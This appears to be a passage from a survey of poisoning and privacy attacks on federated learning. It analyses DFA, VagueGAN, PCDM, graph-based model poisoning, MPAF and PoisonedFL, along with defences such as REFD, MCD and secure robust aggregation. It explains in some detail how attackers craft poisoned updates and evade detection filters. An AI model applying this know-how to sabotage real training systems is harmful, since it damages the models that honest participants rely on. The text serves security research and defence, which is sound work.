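| Predictions on 1,000 images | Standard deviation | Balance $B$ | Confidence $V$ | Score |
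|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in one class, model certain | 300 | 0.0033 | 1.0 | 0.0066 |
| All in one class, model unsure | 300 | 0.0033 | 0.2 | 0.0066 |
| 120 in each of five classes, 80 in the others, model confident | 20 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.095 |
| 110 in each of five classes, 90 in the others, model unsure | 10 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.133 |

The first two scores are the same to two significant figures, even though the models' confidence differs fivefold. The last model is close to guessing, but its predictions are slightly better balanced than those of the confident model above it, so it scores higher and the server would discard the confident model first.

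A larger reference set makes this worse, because the same imbalance has a standard deviation ten times as large in 10,000 images, the number Huang and colleagues used for their main results. They suggest that a server could adjust the weight on each value, but they kept the weights equal, assuming that this made the values equally important.

The formula also gives an odd result at the other end of the scale, where a less balanced model can score higher. A model that assigns exactly 100 images to every class has a balance value of 1. If it moves one image to another class, the standard deviation is 0.45 and the balance value rises to 2.24. This should rarely matter in practice, but it is another sign that the formula needs rescaling.

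REFD still worked against DFA-R, possibly because of the balance value. The attacker gives every DFA-R image the label $\tilde{y}$, so training on them should push the model towards that class, just as in DFA-G. If so, the balance value can detect both attacks and the confidence value adds very little. An experiment with the balance value alone would show whether this is right.

### How well REFD worked

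Huang and colleagues compared REFD with Bulyan, which they considered the most effective existing defence against DFA. On Fashion-MNIST with very heterogeneous data (a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1), accuracy with REFD was over 70% under DFA-R and close to 75% under DFA-G, while accuracy with Bulyan was around 40%. On CIFAR-10 with heterogeneous data, REFD's accuracy was at least twice Bulyan's. When all clients had similar data, the two defences did about equally well on Fashion-MNIST, because honest updates then resemble one another and DFA's stand out.

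At the main heterogeneity setting, Fashion-MNIST accuracy under DFA-G was less than 2% below the 82% reached with no attack or defence. DFA-R still reduced accuracy by about 10%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was almost the same as without an attack, and sometimes slightly higher.

REFD was also the best defence against LIE and the second best against Fang. It did worse than other defences against Min-Max, although Huang and colleagues had listed Min-Max among the attacks that the balance value should detect. They recommend combining REFD with other defences.

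The server in these experiments had an unusually large amount of clean data. The reference set was the full test set of 10,000 images for each task, while all 100 clients together had only 6,000 training images for Fashion-MNIST and 5,000 for CIFAR-10. A server with 10,000 labelled images could train a better model without the clients. Huang and colleagues also tried a more realistic set of 1,000 reference images and found no significant difference, but that is still as much data as 20 CIFAR-10 clients hold. Because the reference set came from the test set, the server also chose updates using predictions on the same images that were later used to measure the model's accuracy.

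REFD's balanced reference set may be hard to get in the cases that motivated DFA. If records of a rare disease are too scarce for an attacker to find, the server may struggle to find an equal number for every diagnosis. FLTrust, another defence, also needs clean data at the server. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning* (2024) found this defence prone to one attack on MNIST and attributed this to FLTrust's assumption, often false in practice, that the server's data mirror the clients' data. REFD needs equal numbers per class rather than the clients' own mix. But honest clients with data from only a few classes may train models that favour those classes, and REFD could misclassify these clients as attackers.

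Because the server discards exactly two updates in every round, it would make errors even if the scores ranked every client perfectly. In the 36% of rounds with fewer than two malicious clients, it discards at least one honest update, and in the 32% with three or more, it accepts at least one malicious update.

In REFD, the server also knows the correct label of every reference image, but it uses these labels, the most useful information in the set, only to balance the set. A model that confidently assigned every class to a different one, with its predictions spread evenly across classes, would get an excellent score with an accuracy of zero. Checking each model's accuracy on the reference images would catch this with almost no extra computation, since the server has already run the model on them. The GAN-based audit in *PDGAN* does use accuracy, though on generated images. Neither defence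 works with ordinary secure aggregation.

### The lack of independent tests

There appears to be no independent test of DFA or REFD from 2025 or 2026. *SoK: Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2025) compares poisoning attacks across many defences, but its average results for data poisoning include label flipping and several backdoors, not DFA. The CIFAR-10 comparison in *Heterogeneity-Oblivious Robust Federated Learning* covers the three attacks that Huang and colleagues used as baselines, but not DFA.

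That comparison does support one part of the original results. At a heterogeneity setting of 0.5, Min-Max did more damage than LIE or Fang with both multi-Krum and Bulyan, as it had in the DFA experiments. With multi-Krum, accuracy was 36.40% under Min-Max, 40.12% under LIE and 41.88% under Fang. With median, Min-Max did the least damage of the three (45.25%, against 40.90% for LIE and 41.10% for Fang), whereas Huang and colleagues had found it far more harmful than LIE with median on CIFAR-10. If the ranking of well-known attacks can change this much between experiments, DFA's narrow leads over Min-Max could easily disappear in another experiment.

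## Later untargeted attacks, with and without a generator

An untargeted attacker doesn't need a generator, since a malicious client with data can spoil a model by mislabelling that data or adding noise to it. On CIFAR-10, even DFA-R did about as much damage with an untrained filter as with a trained one. Later attackers have still built GANs, diffusion models and graph autoencoders, mainly to make harmful updates harder to spot. Others send a made-up update, using neither data nor a generator.

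### VagueGAN

Sun and colleagues introduced VagueGAN in 2023 and extended the work in 2024. The attacker controls ordinary clients and has their data. The researchers wanted poisoned images that have correct labels and look plausible but are too noisy to learn from properly. Before federated training starts, each malicious client trains a conditional GAN on its own images, then replaces all of them with the same number of generated ones. It then trains normally on these images.

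The objective differs from that of an ordinary GAN only by a suppression factor $\kappa$ between 0 and 1:

$$\min_G\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\log\big((1+\kappa)D(x)\big)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log\big(1-(1+\kappa)D(G(z))\big)\big]$$

The factor is meant to weaken the discriminator, so that the generator stops short of a good imitation. Sun and colleagues calculate that the best discriminator outputs $p_{\text{data}}/((1+\kappa)(p_{\text{data}}+p_g))$. They set this to one half and conclude that

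$$p_g(x)=\frac{1-\kappa}{1+\kappa}\,p_{\text{data}}(x)$$

This equation can hold only if $\kappa$ is zero, because both sides are probability distributions and must each add up to 1. With $\kappa=0.2$, the generated distribution would add up to two thirds. In theory, the factor doesn't change what the generator is trained to do. If $D'$ stands for $(1+\kappa)D$, the formula is the ordinary GAN objective for $D'$, so the generator still does best by copying the real data exactly. The only difference is that the discriminator then outputs 0.42 instead of 0.5.

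The factor did have an effect in practice, presumably because real training stops well before this optimum. On Fashion-MNIST, raising $\kappa$ from 0.1 to 0.4 increased the damage but made the poisoned models easier to tell from honest ones. Training the GAN for longer reduced the damage and made the poisoned models harder to tell apart, and eventually the images were no longer vague. The damage therefore seems to come from the generator's imperfect training. The objective does not reward the generator for harming a classifier, and the generator gets no feedback from the global model, unlike the one in DFA-G.

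In the main experiments, the server picked ten of the 60 clients per round and used no defence. The table gives the global model's accuracy when 30% of clients were malicious and all clients had similar data. Mini-ImageNet is a set of photographs in 100 classes.

| Dataset | No attack | Label flipping | Heavy noise | VagueGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.73% | 98.11% | 98.11% | 97.46% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 87.97% | 85.48% | 85.56% | 84.77% |
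| CIFAR-10 | 76.28% | 72.85% | 73.11% | 71.93% |
| CIFAR-100 | 55.71% | 46.68% | 48.58% | 39.38% |
| Mini-ImageNet | 49.25% | 42.01% | 36.17% | 29.35% |

The label-flipping attack is a weak comparison because it changes the labels of only some classes (one of the ten on the ten-class tasks). Heavy noise is a fairer comparison because it alters every image, as VagueGAN does. VagueGAN lowered accuracy more than heavy noise did on all five datasets, but the difference was only about a point or less on the three easier ones, compared with 9.2 points on CIFAR-100 and 6.8 on Mini-ImageNet. With 5% malicious clients, VagueGAN lowered accuracy by only 0.12 points on MNIST and 1.34 on CIFAR-10.

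### Detecting a client that varies too little

VagueGAN's main advantage is that it is hard to detect. Many defences use principal component analysis (PCA), which reduces each client's model to a few coordinates that capture most of the variation between models. The server then looks for clients far from the rest. In a test with four malicious clients out of 20, a PCA defence found 3.5 on average when they flipped labels, but only 0.6 when they used VagueGAN.

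Sun and colleagues noticed, however, that the models from a VagueGAN client hardly changed position from one round to the next. They attribute this to the similarity of the GAN's images. Their defence, MCD (short for model consistency-based defence), measures it. The server stores each client's models over 80 rounds as two-dimensional points $\theta_t$ and calculates a centre and a footprint for client $i$:

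$$c_i=\frac{1}{|Q_i|}\sum_{t\in Q_i}\theta_t\qquad\qquad d_i=\frac{1}{|Q_i|}\sum_{t\in Q_i}\|\theta_t-c_i\|$$

Here $Q_i$ is the set of rounds in which the client took part. The server also needs baseline values, $c_b$ and $d_b$, which it gets from a client it trusts completely and from others that resemble that client. The server can play the part of the trusted client by training a model itself. Each client then gets an abnormality score:

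$$h_i=\lambda_1\frac{\|c_i-c_b\|}{d_b}+\lambda_2\,|d_b-d_i|$$

The server removes clients whose score exceeds the median by a set factor. Label flipping mostly shifts the centre, whereas VagueGAN shrinks the footprint. In one published example, the baseline footprint was 5.55. Honest clients' footprints ranged from 3.29 to 8.33, and those of the four malicious clients ranged from 0.92 to 1.35.

Some of the published scores do not match the formula. Two honest clients with footprints above 8 should score about 6, but their scores in the table are 0.43 and 0.67. The experiment apparently counted only footprints smaller than the baseline. The malicious clients have the highest scores under both calculations.

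MCD detected an average of 3.9 VagueGAN clients when there were four, and 5.8 when there were six. After it removed the six, accuracy was 87.89%, almost the same as without an attack. Losing those clients' data therefore hardly mattered, which suggests that the poison itself caused the drop in accuracy under VagueGAN.

These tests used only Fashion-MNIST and clients with similar data. When clients' data differ, an honest client with unusual data may also have an unusual centre or footprint. MCD also needs many models from the same client. With five of 20 clients taking part per round, each sends about 20 models in 80 rounds, but in a network of a million phones most clients would take part once or not at all. Sun and colleagues add that MCD depends on the attacker using the same VagueGAN throughout, and that a more varied attack could evade it.

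### PCDM

Largely the same group later built such an attack in *PCDM* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026), replacing the GAN with a diffusion model, whose output is more varied. The attacker again controls real clients, trains the generator on their data, and replaces their images with generated ones that keep the correct labels.

A diffusion model learns by predicting the noise that someone has added to an image. PCDM also adds a "poisoning vector" $v$ of random numbers, which a function $r$ reshapes to fit the image. The network $\epsilon_\theta$ is trained to minimise

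$$\Big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta\big(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,(x_0+r(v))+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,\;t\big)\Big\|^2$$

where $x_0$ is the original image, $\epsilon$ is the noise, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the image disappears into the noise. When the finished model makes new images, it adds the vector again at every denoising step. The vector's mean shifts the images away from the real ones, and its spread makes them more varied. Sun and colleagues argue that the vector leaves the noising stage unchanged, but this contradicts their own objective, where they add it to the image before the noise.

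An ordinary diffusion model uses about 1,000 small steps, while PCDM usually uses 20 larger ones. To end with equally noisy images, an average PCDM step has to replace about 22% of the remaining signal's variance with noise, instead of about 0.5%. Such large steps are hard to reverse accurately, and the resulting flaws are useful to the attacker. PCDM is also faster than ordinary diffusion. On a data-centre graphics processor, training the model and making 3,000 CIFAR-10 images took 211 seconds, compared with 1,445 for ordinary diffusion and 189 for VagueGAN.

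PCDM's generator gets no feedback from a classifier either. Images from the ordinary diffusion model had little effect on the global model, so an attacker who already has data gains little from a generator that works properly. The attack needs images that are wrong enough to interfere with learning but close enough to real ones that the resulting updates look normal.

Sun and colleagues describe PCDM as consistently more damaging than earlier attacks, particularly on complex datasets such as CIFAR-100. Their accuracy figures for CIFAR-100 don't support this:

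| Malicious clients | VagueGAN, similar data | PCDM, similar data | VagueGAN, differing data | PCDM, differing data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51.5% | 52.1% | 51.0% | 49.7% |
| 10% | 48.3% | 47.6% | 49.0% | 47.0% |
| 20% | 42.4% | 44.7% | 41.0% | 41.3% |
| 30% | 39.4% | 37.3% | 35.1% | 37.2% |

VagueGAN did more damage than PCDM in four of the eight cases. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, PCDM usually did more damage, but never by more than 1.5 points.

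Even these small differences may not be due to the attacks. The PCDM paper's figures for VagueGAN, the other earlier attacks and the model without an attack all match those in the 2024 VagueGAN paper after rounding. Separate experiments would be unlikely to agree so exactly, especially as the VagueGAN paper describes a system of 60 clients with 10 per round and the PCDM paper one of 100 clients with 20 per round. If only the PCDM results are new, the paper is comparing attacks on two different systems.

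### PCDM against robust aggregation

A separate experiment with a ResNet-18 tested PCDM against three robust aggregation rules. SignGuard groups updates by the signs of their values and filters them by size. LASA first sets small values in each update to zero, then filters the updates layer by layer. Unlike the DFA experiments, this one includes runs with each defence and no attack.

| Server's rule | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, 30% malicious | CIFAR-100, no attack | CIFAR-100, 30% malicious |
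|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 90.25% | 84.73% | 65.99% | 55.26% |
| Multi-Krum | 83.51% | 82.79% | 52.66% | 50.68% |
| SignGuard | 89.90% | 85.32% | 63.64% | 56.83% |
| LASA | 91.95% | 85.84% | 63.96% | 61.15% |

Sun and colleagues conclude that PCDM is a substantial threat to all of these defences. This overstates the threat to multi-Krum, against which the attack lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.0 on CIFAR-100. Multi-Krum itself did much more harm, lowering accuracy by 6.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 13.3 on CIFAR-100 with no attackers, so plain averaging would have given higher accuracy even with 30% malicious clients. LASA limited the loss on CIFAR-100 to 2.8 points, but on CIFAR-10 accuracy fell by 6.1 points, slightly more than with plain averaging.

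The experiment didn't include VagueGAN or simple noise, so it is impossible to tell how much the diffusion model helped the attack get past these rules. In separate tests on Fashion-MNIST, MCD detected noise and VagueGAN fairly well but could not reliably detect PCDM.

### Generating updates instead of images

A generator can also produce the update itself. *Data-Agnostic Model Poisoning against Federated Learning* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2023; not the Li of *DarkFed*) describes an attacker who has no training data but controls a legitimate device on a wireless network and can overhear the models that other clients within radio range send. Huang and colleagues assumed that encryption hides clients' updates, but Li, Zheng and colleagues argue that attackers can sometimes break it. Their attack is "data-agnostic", but it needs much more information than DFA.

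The attacker wants a malicious model $w_a$ that makes the new global model $w_g$ as bad as possible while staying close to it:

$$\max_{w_a}\;F(w_g)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|w_a-w_g\|\le d_T$$

Here $F$ is the loss on all clients' data and $d_T$ is the largest distance expected to escape detection. The attacker has none of this data, and Li and colleagues do not explain how the attacker calculates $F$ without it.

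To build $w_a$, the attacker treats the overheard models as a graph, with one node for each client and links that show how similar their models are. The attack then has four steps:

1. The attacker puts the models in a matrix $\mathcal{F}$, one per row, and their similarities in a matrix $A$.
2. From $A$, the attacker calculates the graph's Laplacian, $\text{diag}(A)-A$, and decomposes it as $B\Sigma B^{T}$. The product $S=B^{-1}\mathcal{F}$ then describes the models' content separately from the pattern of similarities.
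3. A graph autoencoder compresses the graph and rebuilds it with altered similarities, $\hat{A}$.
4. The attacker decomposes the altered graph in the same way to get $\hat{B}$, calculates $\hat{B}S$, and sends one row of the result to the server.

The malicious model is therefore a new mixture of honest ones, which helps it to look normal.

Li and colleagues tested the attack on support vector machines, with five honest devices and one attacker. Without an attack, accuracy rose to 96%, presumably on MNIST. Under attack, the global model's accuracy fluctuated around 82% on MNIST, 81% on Fashion-MNIST and 25% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 figure is hard to interpret because support vector machines do poorly on that dataset anyway. When the attacker could overhear 25 devices instead of three, average accuracy fell by a further 11 to 16%, depending on the dataset, so the attack depends heavily on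 access to other clients' models.

The malicious model was usually closer to the global model than the honest ones. This gets it past a defence that discards distant models, but a client that is always unusually close might look suspicious, for much the same reason that MCD detects VagueGAN. In another test, an ordinary variational autoencoder, which ignores the links between clients, produced models that were much further away and easy to detect, so the graph seems to help mainly with concealment.

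The paper also derives an upper bound on the final loss and presents it as proof that the global model converges to a worse solution. An upper bound limits the damage but doesn't guarantee that there will be any. The setup does reveal a more practical weakness in federated averaging, which weights clients by the dataset sizes they report. If five honest clients have 100 images each and an attacker with no images claims to have 500, the attacker gets half the total weight.

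*Undermining Federated Learning Accuracy in EdgeIoT via Variational Graph Auto-Encoders* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor to this attack that also works from overheard models. With five honest devices and two attackers, the devices' accuracy fluctuated between 50% and 70% on CIFAR-10 and between 50% and 80% on Fashion-MNIST. The paper gives no results without an attack, so the size of the damage is unknown. In a test with three attackers, the attackers' models were again closer to the global model than the honest devices' models were.

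### Pushing in one direction

Some attackers need neither data nor other clients' updates and do not train anything. In *MPAF*, Cao and Gong (2022) have the attacker pick a base model with low accuracy, such as one with random weights. In every round, each malicious client sends an update that points from the current global model $w(t)$ to the base model $w'$:

$$u=\lambda\,(w'-w(t))$$

The factor $\lambda$ makes the update larger, as in model replacement. Norm clipping shortens the update but keeps its direction, so the global model still moves towards $w'$, only more slowly. Cao and Gong report that the attack significantly reduces accuracy even when the server combines norm clipping with classical defences. However, a rule such as multi-Krum should easily discard very long updates.

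Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) developed this idea further with PoisonedFL, in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*. They argue that earlier attacks partly cancel themselves out because their malicious updates change direction from round to round. PoisonedFL's attacker chooses a random sign for each parameter at the start and keeps it throughout. The attacker varies only the size of the updates, based on how the global model has been moving, which gives some indication of whether the server is accepting them.

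A simple model shows why a fixed direction matters. Suppose that attackers push the global model by a distance $a$ each round, and that honest training then undoes a tenth of the total displacement from earlier rounds. If the direction is fixed, the displacement follows

$$d_{t+1}=0.9\,d_t+a$$

and levels off at $10a$. If the direction is random each time, the pushes are nearly perpendicular in a model with many parameters, so their squares add up instead:

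$$d_{t+1}^2=0.81\,d_t^2+a^2$$

The displacement then levels off at about $2.3a$. The same effort therefore moves the model more than four times as far when the direction is fixed. The attacker does not need to choose the direction carefully, because a trained network usually stops working if its weights move far enough in almost any direction.

In Sun and colleagues' VagueGAN experiments, honest clients could undo the attack. Accuracy usually fell after a round with more than two malicious clients, then recovered after a few rounds with fewer. Recovery took longer on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet than on the two easier datasets. Honest clients may undo less of a DFA-G attack, because its attacker keeps the same false label throughout.

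Xie and colleagues tested PoisonedFL on five datasets and report that it broke eight defences and did more damage than seven earlier attacks. They also designed defences against it, then adapted the attack to break those too. If these results hold up, an attacker can do severe untargeted damage without a generator, even with no data.

### How many malicious clients are realistic?

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2022) argue in *Back to the Drawing Board* that most experiments on untargeted poisoning assume far too many malicious clients. Large production systems can have millions of clients, so controlling a fifth of them would mean compromising hundreds of thousands of phones. They consider it realistic for at most about 0.1% of clients to be malicious, and conclude that at that level even simple, low-overhead defences make federated learning highly robust.

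Suppose that 1,000 out of a million phones are malicious and the server picks 100 per round. About 90% of rounds would then include no malicious phone. Most of the others would include only one, with a hundredth of the total weight, and many rounds of honest training could repair the damage before another malicious phone was picked.

Cao and Gong answer that attackers can add fake clients instead of compromising real ones. Imitating a phone in software costs much less than taking control of a real one. But the number of fakes needed grows with the system. To make up 20% of a system with a million honest clients, an attacker would need 250,000 fakes, and even 1% would take about 10,000. Whether this is feasible depends on how carefully the operator checks new clients. A company that runs its own app on verified phones could make adding fakes very difficult, while an open project that accepts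 anonymous volunteers might not notice them.

Some attacks are also easier to run with fake clients than others. DFA, MPAF and PoisonedFL need only the global model. A VagueGAN or PCDM attacker needs some real data, although one trained generator could supply many fake clients. The graph attacks are harder to scale up because a device can overhear only clients within range.

Newer experiments have not settled the dispute, because most still use large malicious shares. The share was between 5% and 30% in the PCDM experiments and at least 29% in the experiments on the 2025 graph attack. At 5%, with similar data and no defence, PCDM lowered accuracy by 0.2 points on MNIST, 2.2 on CIFAR-10 and 3.6 on CIFAR-100. At 0.1%, the effect would probably be too small to measure. The *DarkFed* tests, in which two attacks stopped working at a share of 1%, were closer to realistic conditions, but they used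 backdoors rather than untargeted attacks.

The objection therefore seems sound for large systems where the attacker has to compromise real devices, but weaker where anyone can easily register clients. It also matters less in cross-silo systems. If ten hospitals train a model together, one malicious hospital makes up 10% of the clients, though an attacker would find it much harder to fake a hospital than a phone.

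## How the goals differ in objective, access, evidence and defence

Suppose that a model with three classes gives three images these probabilities:

| Image | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Loss for class 1 | Loss against an even spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.105 | 2.032 |
| B | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.079 | 1.099 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 3.912 | 1.780 |

The loss for class 1 is $-\log p_1$. The loss against an even spread is the average of $-\log p_c$ over the three classes, and its lowest possible value is $\log 3$, or about 1.099.

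An attacker who wants to imitate class 1, as in *PoisonGAN*, minimises the loss for class 1 and picks A (0.105). In the DFA-R attack of Huang and colleagues, the attacker minimises the loss against an even spread and picks B (1.099). In their DFA-G attack, with class 1 as the fixed class, the attacker maximises the loss for class 1 and picks C (3.912). Imitation and DFA-G thus use the same expression with opposite signs:

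$$\text{imitation: }\min_G\,\mathbb{E}_z[-\log p_1(G(z))]\qquad\qquad\text{DFA-G: }\max_G\,\mathbb{E}_z[-\log p_1(G(z))]$$

The attacker then trains the model on the chosen image with a false label. With cross-entropy, one training step pushes the model's raw score for class $c$ in proportion to $y_c-p_c$, where $y_c$ is 1 for the label and 0 for the other classes:

| Image and false label | Push on class 1 | Push on class 2 | Push on class 3 |
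|---|---|---|---|
| A, labelled 2 | −0.90 | +0.95 | −0.05 |
| B, labelled 1 | +0.66 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| C, labelled 1 | +0.98 | −0.49 | −0.49 |

Training on A shifts the model's output from class 1 to class 2 and hardly affects class 3, which suits a targeted attacker. Training on B or C raises class 1 and lowers both other classes, which suits an attacker who wants errors everywhere. The push from C is about one and a half times as strong as the push from B, but the strength of a single push does not determine which attack does more harm. In the main experiments, DFA-G did more damage than DFA-R in nine of the twelve combinations of dataset and defence, mostly by less than four points, while DFA-R did about twice as much damage as DFA-G with trimmed mean on Fashion-MNIST.

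DFA-G's objective does not depend on how the model divides the remaining probability. An image with probabilities of 0.02, 0.96 and 0.02 has the same loss as C, so a perfect picture of class 2 would serve the attacker equally well. DFA-G can therefore meet its objective with or without an imitation.

### What the example leaves out

The probabilities do not show what an image looks like, so Image A could be random noise. Hitaj and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which a network classified a random-looking image as an aeroplane and a slightly altered photograph of a school bus as an ostrich.

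pGAN, the attack on centrally held training sets, deals with this by adding a discriminator that learns from real images. If two images have the same three probabilities but only one looks genuine, the discriminator tells them apart and the generator learns to prefer the genuine-looking one.

Training a substitute, as in DaST, needs a second set of probabilities, because the generator learns from the disagreement between two models. Suppose the probabilities above come from the victim, and the substitute gives 0.88, 0.06 and 0.06 for A and 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20 for C. The KL divergence between the two models' outputs is 0.002 for A and 0.81 for C, so the generator should make more images like C. Once the substitute has learned to classify those images as the victim does, they are no longer useful and the generator has to find others. An imitator's generator does not have to do this, since a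 good likeness of class 1 remains useful.

### The goals side by side

The table describes one well-known attack for each goal, with separate columns for a spying client and a spying server. Later attacks with the same goal can differ. In PoiCGAN, for example, the attacker has real images of the victim class.

| | Poison a central training set | Fool a finished model | Spy as a client | Spy as the server | Plant chosen errors in a federated model | Ruin a federated model |
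|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | pGAN | DaST | Hitaj and colleagues | mGAN-AI | *PoisonGAN* | DFA-R, DFA-G |
| Attacker's position | Supplies part of the training set | Outside user who sends queries | Client | Server | Client | Fake clients |
| Data held | The victim's training data | None until the last step, then an image to alter | None, or only other classes | A set resembling the clients' data | None of the victim class | None |
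| Access to the model | Its design, to train a copy | Answers to queries | Weights every round | Weights and each client's update | Weights every round | Weights every round |
| What trains the generator | A discriminator and a classifier | Disagreement between victim and substitute | The shared model's probability for the private class | A discriminator that starts from the victim's update | The global model's probability for the victim class | The global model's loss against an even spread or a fixed class |
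| Must samples look real? | Yes, to pass filters | No | Yes, the likeness is the aim | Yes, and typical of one client | Enough for the error to carry over to real images | No |
| Where samples go | The training set | The victim as queries, the substitute as training data | Attacker keeps them and trains on them with a false label | Server keeps them | Attacker's local training, with a false label | Attacker's local training, with one false label |
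| What counts as success | Higher error, overall or for a chosen class | Altered inputs that the victim misclassifies | Likeness to the private class | Likeness to one client's data | A frequent chosen error in a model that otherwise works | Lower overall accuracy |

Both DaST and DFA are "data-free", but DaST's attacker gets only answers to queries, while DFA's attacker receives all the weights in every round.

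Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues argue that the usual division between "white-box" attackers, who can see inside the model, and "black-box" attackers, who cannot, does not fit federated learning. They also consider what the attacker knows about the training process and the clients' data. In their scheme, a server knows which clients took part in a round, which labels each client holds and sometimes how much data each has. A DFA attacker has only "partial" client-side knowledge under this scheme, because it lacks the data a client normally has.

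Whether a sample has to look real depends partly on where it goes. A filter may inspect pGAN's images, and a privacy attacker wants to look at the reconstruction. DFA's images never leave the attacker's computer.

### Why the success rates cannot be ranked

The highest success rate in DFA's main results is 77.56%. PoiCGAN's average is 83.97%, and DaST reached 98.35% against one model. Each figure measures something different, so they do not show that DaST is the strongest attack.

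Suppose a test set has 1,000 images from each of ten classes. A model classifies 800 images from each class correctly, and its errors are spread evenly over the wrong classes. A targeted attack makes the model classify as class 2 500 of the class 1 images that it previously classified correctly. A separate untargeted attack halves the model's accuracy and leaves the errors evenly spread.

| Attack | Accuracy afterwards | Relative loss of accuracy | Class 1 images classified as class 2 |
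|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 75% | 6.25% | 52% |
| Untargeted | 40% | 50% | 7% |

Each attack looks about eight times as successful as the other when judged by its own measure. A DaST attack would score zero on relative loss of accuracy, because the victim classifies unaltered images as before. A spying server that only analyses the updates also does not change accuracy.

Even the DFA rates are hard to compare across datasets. They use the highest accuracy that the attacked model reached, which is unlikely to be below the 10% expected from guessing. The largest loss one can reasonably expect is then

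$$\frac{82-10}{82}=87.8\%\quad\text{on Fashion-MNIST}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{50-10}{50}=80\%\quad\text{on CIFAR-10.}$$

With trimmed mean, DFA-G's rate of 75.00% on CIFAR-10 is 94% of the maximum for that dataset, while DFA-R's 73.29% on Fashion-MNIST is about 83% of its maximum. So although the two rates are similar, the CIFAR-10 model learned almost nothing, while the Fashion-MNIST model still learned something.

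The attackers also use different resources. In the experiments, DaST's attacker sent millions of queries, pGAN's replaced up to 40% of a training set, and DFA's controlled 20% of the clients. Queries and fake clients have no common unit of comparison. An attacker who can register accounts cheaply but must pay for every query might prefer a federated attack, even with a much lower success rate.

Papers on spying attacks often report no success rate. In the MNIST results, Hitaj and colleagues printed each generated digit below the training image closest to it in pixel values. MNIST has about 6,000 training images of each digit, so any well-drawn 3 is likely to have a close match among them. A better test would also find the closest match in an equally large set of images not used in training. If the generated digits were just as close to these images, the generator would have learned what a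 3 looks like but nothing specific to the victim's 3s.

### Where the goals mix

An attacker may use false labels to learn about a victim's data rather than to damage the model. In an example from Hitaj and colleagues, an attacker generates pictures of Alice and labels them as Eve, so that the victim's device reveals more about Alice's face when its training corrects the error.

A *PoisonGAN* attacker who wanted a face-recognition system to mistake Alice for Eve would do almost the same. The spy uses the false label as a means to reconstruction, which is the spy's goal. The poisoner uses reconstruction only as a means, and the false label leads directly to the misidentification the poisoner wants.

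The spy benefits when an honest client corrects the planted error, whereas the poisoner needs the error to survive and so scales up the update. An unusually large update is therefore weak evidence of poisoning rather than spying, but the server cannot infer the attacker's goal from a normal-sized one. The server may not need to know the goal, since discarding the update both removes the planted error and stops the spy from provoking further corrections.

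Discarding updates does not stop a spy who leaves out the false label, because that spy can send honest updates. Hitaj's attack still produced pictures without the label, though they were less clear.

Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues write that most earlier surveys cover privacy or security alone, although their own table lists several as covering attacks and defences of both kinds. Separating the two makes classification easier but can hide that a defence against one kind of attack may help the other.

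### What secure aggregation hides

Secure aggregation is the clearest case. In a common version, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number. One client adds the number to its update and the other subtracts it from its own. For example, a malicious client 3 might share the number 4 with client 1 and 9 with client 2, while clients 1 and 2 share 7.

| Client | True update | Masks | What the server receives |
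|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | +7, +4 | 11.2 |
| 2 | 0.3 | −7, +9 | 2.3 |
| 3 | −5.0 | −4, −9 | −18.0 |
| Sum | −4.5 | 0 | −4.5 |

The masks cancel out, so the server gets the right sum without learning any client's update. Real protocols use much larger random numbers and can recover the sum when a client drops out. Masking blocks a passive mGAN-AI attack, which needs the victim's own update, but it also protects client 3 by hiding its update of −5.0. With the true updates, a server could see that −5.0 is unusual, or use the median, 0.2, instead of the average, −1.5. The median of the masked values, 2.3, is useless because it depends on the random masks.

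The server could still test the combined model on clean images and reject the whole round if accuracy dropped, but it would not know which clients to exclude. In DFA's main setting, only about one round in ten has no malicious client. A server that rejected all the others would waste most of the honest clients' work.

The masks do not affect a spying client. In 2017, Hitaj and colleagues argued that Google's secure aggregation protocol would not stop their attack, because it was meant to hide updates from the server, whereas their attacker is another user who receives the trained model. They based this on published descriptions and did not test it. The reasoning seems sound, since clients must be able to read the global model to train it. They also concluded that designs with more encryption would remain open to some forms of the attack.

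They go further and call federated learning potentially more dangerous than centralised learning, where only the company that holds the data can violate users' privacy. That comparison is based on the number of possible attackers and leaves out what each can see. A company with a central dataset has the actual photographs, while a client with a generator gets at best a likeness of a class.

### Filtering updates that the server cannot read

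Several groups have tried to run robust aggregation on hidden updates. *Privacy-Preserving and Verifiable Approximate Distributed Coded Computing* (2026) notes that researchers typically design robust rules without considering privacy and assume that the server can read the updates. It combines existing rules with coded computing, which spreads a calculation over several machines in encoded pieces.

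Comparisons are a large part of the difficulty. Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, explain that the steps of a hidden calculation must not reveal anything. An ordinary program that compares 900 with 100 can stop at the first digit, but a private one has to go through every digit because stopping early would reveal where the numbers differ. Median, trimmed mean and Krum all involve sorting or comparing, so the extra work adds up.

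*Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) splits every update into two shares, one for each of two servers. A client might split −5.0 into 8.3 and −13.3. Neither share alone reveals the update. Each server can add up its own shares, but the servers have to exchange messages to multiply two hidden values. Calculating the distance between two updates takes one multiplication per parameter. For 32 clients and a model with 11 million parameters, comparing all 496 pairs of updates takes about 5.5 billion multiplications per round.

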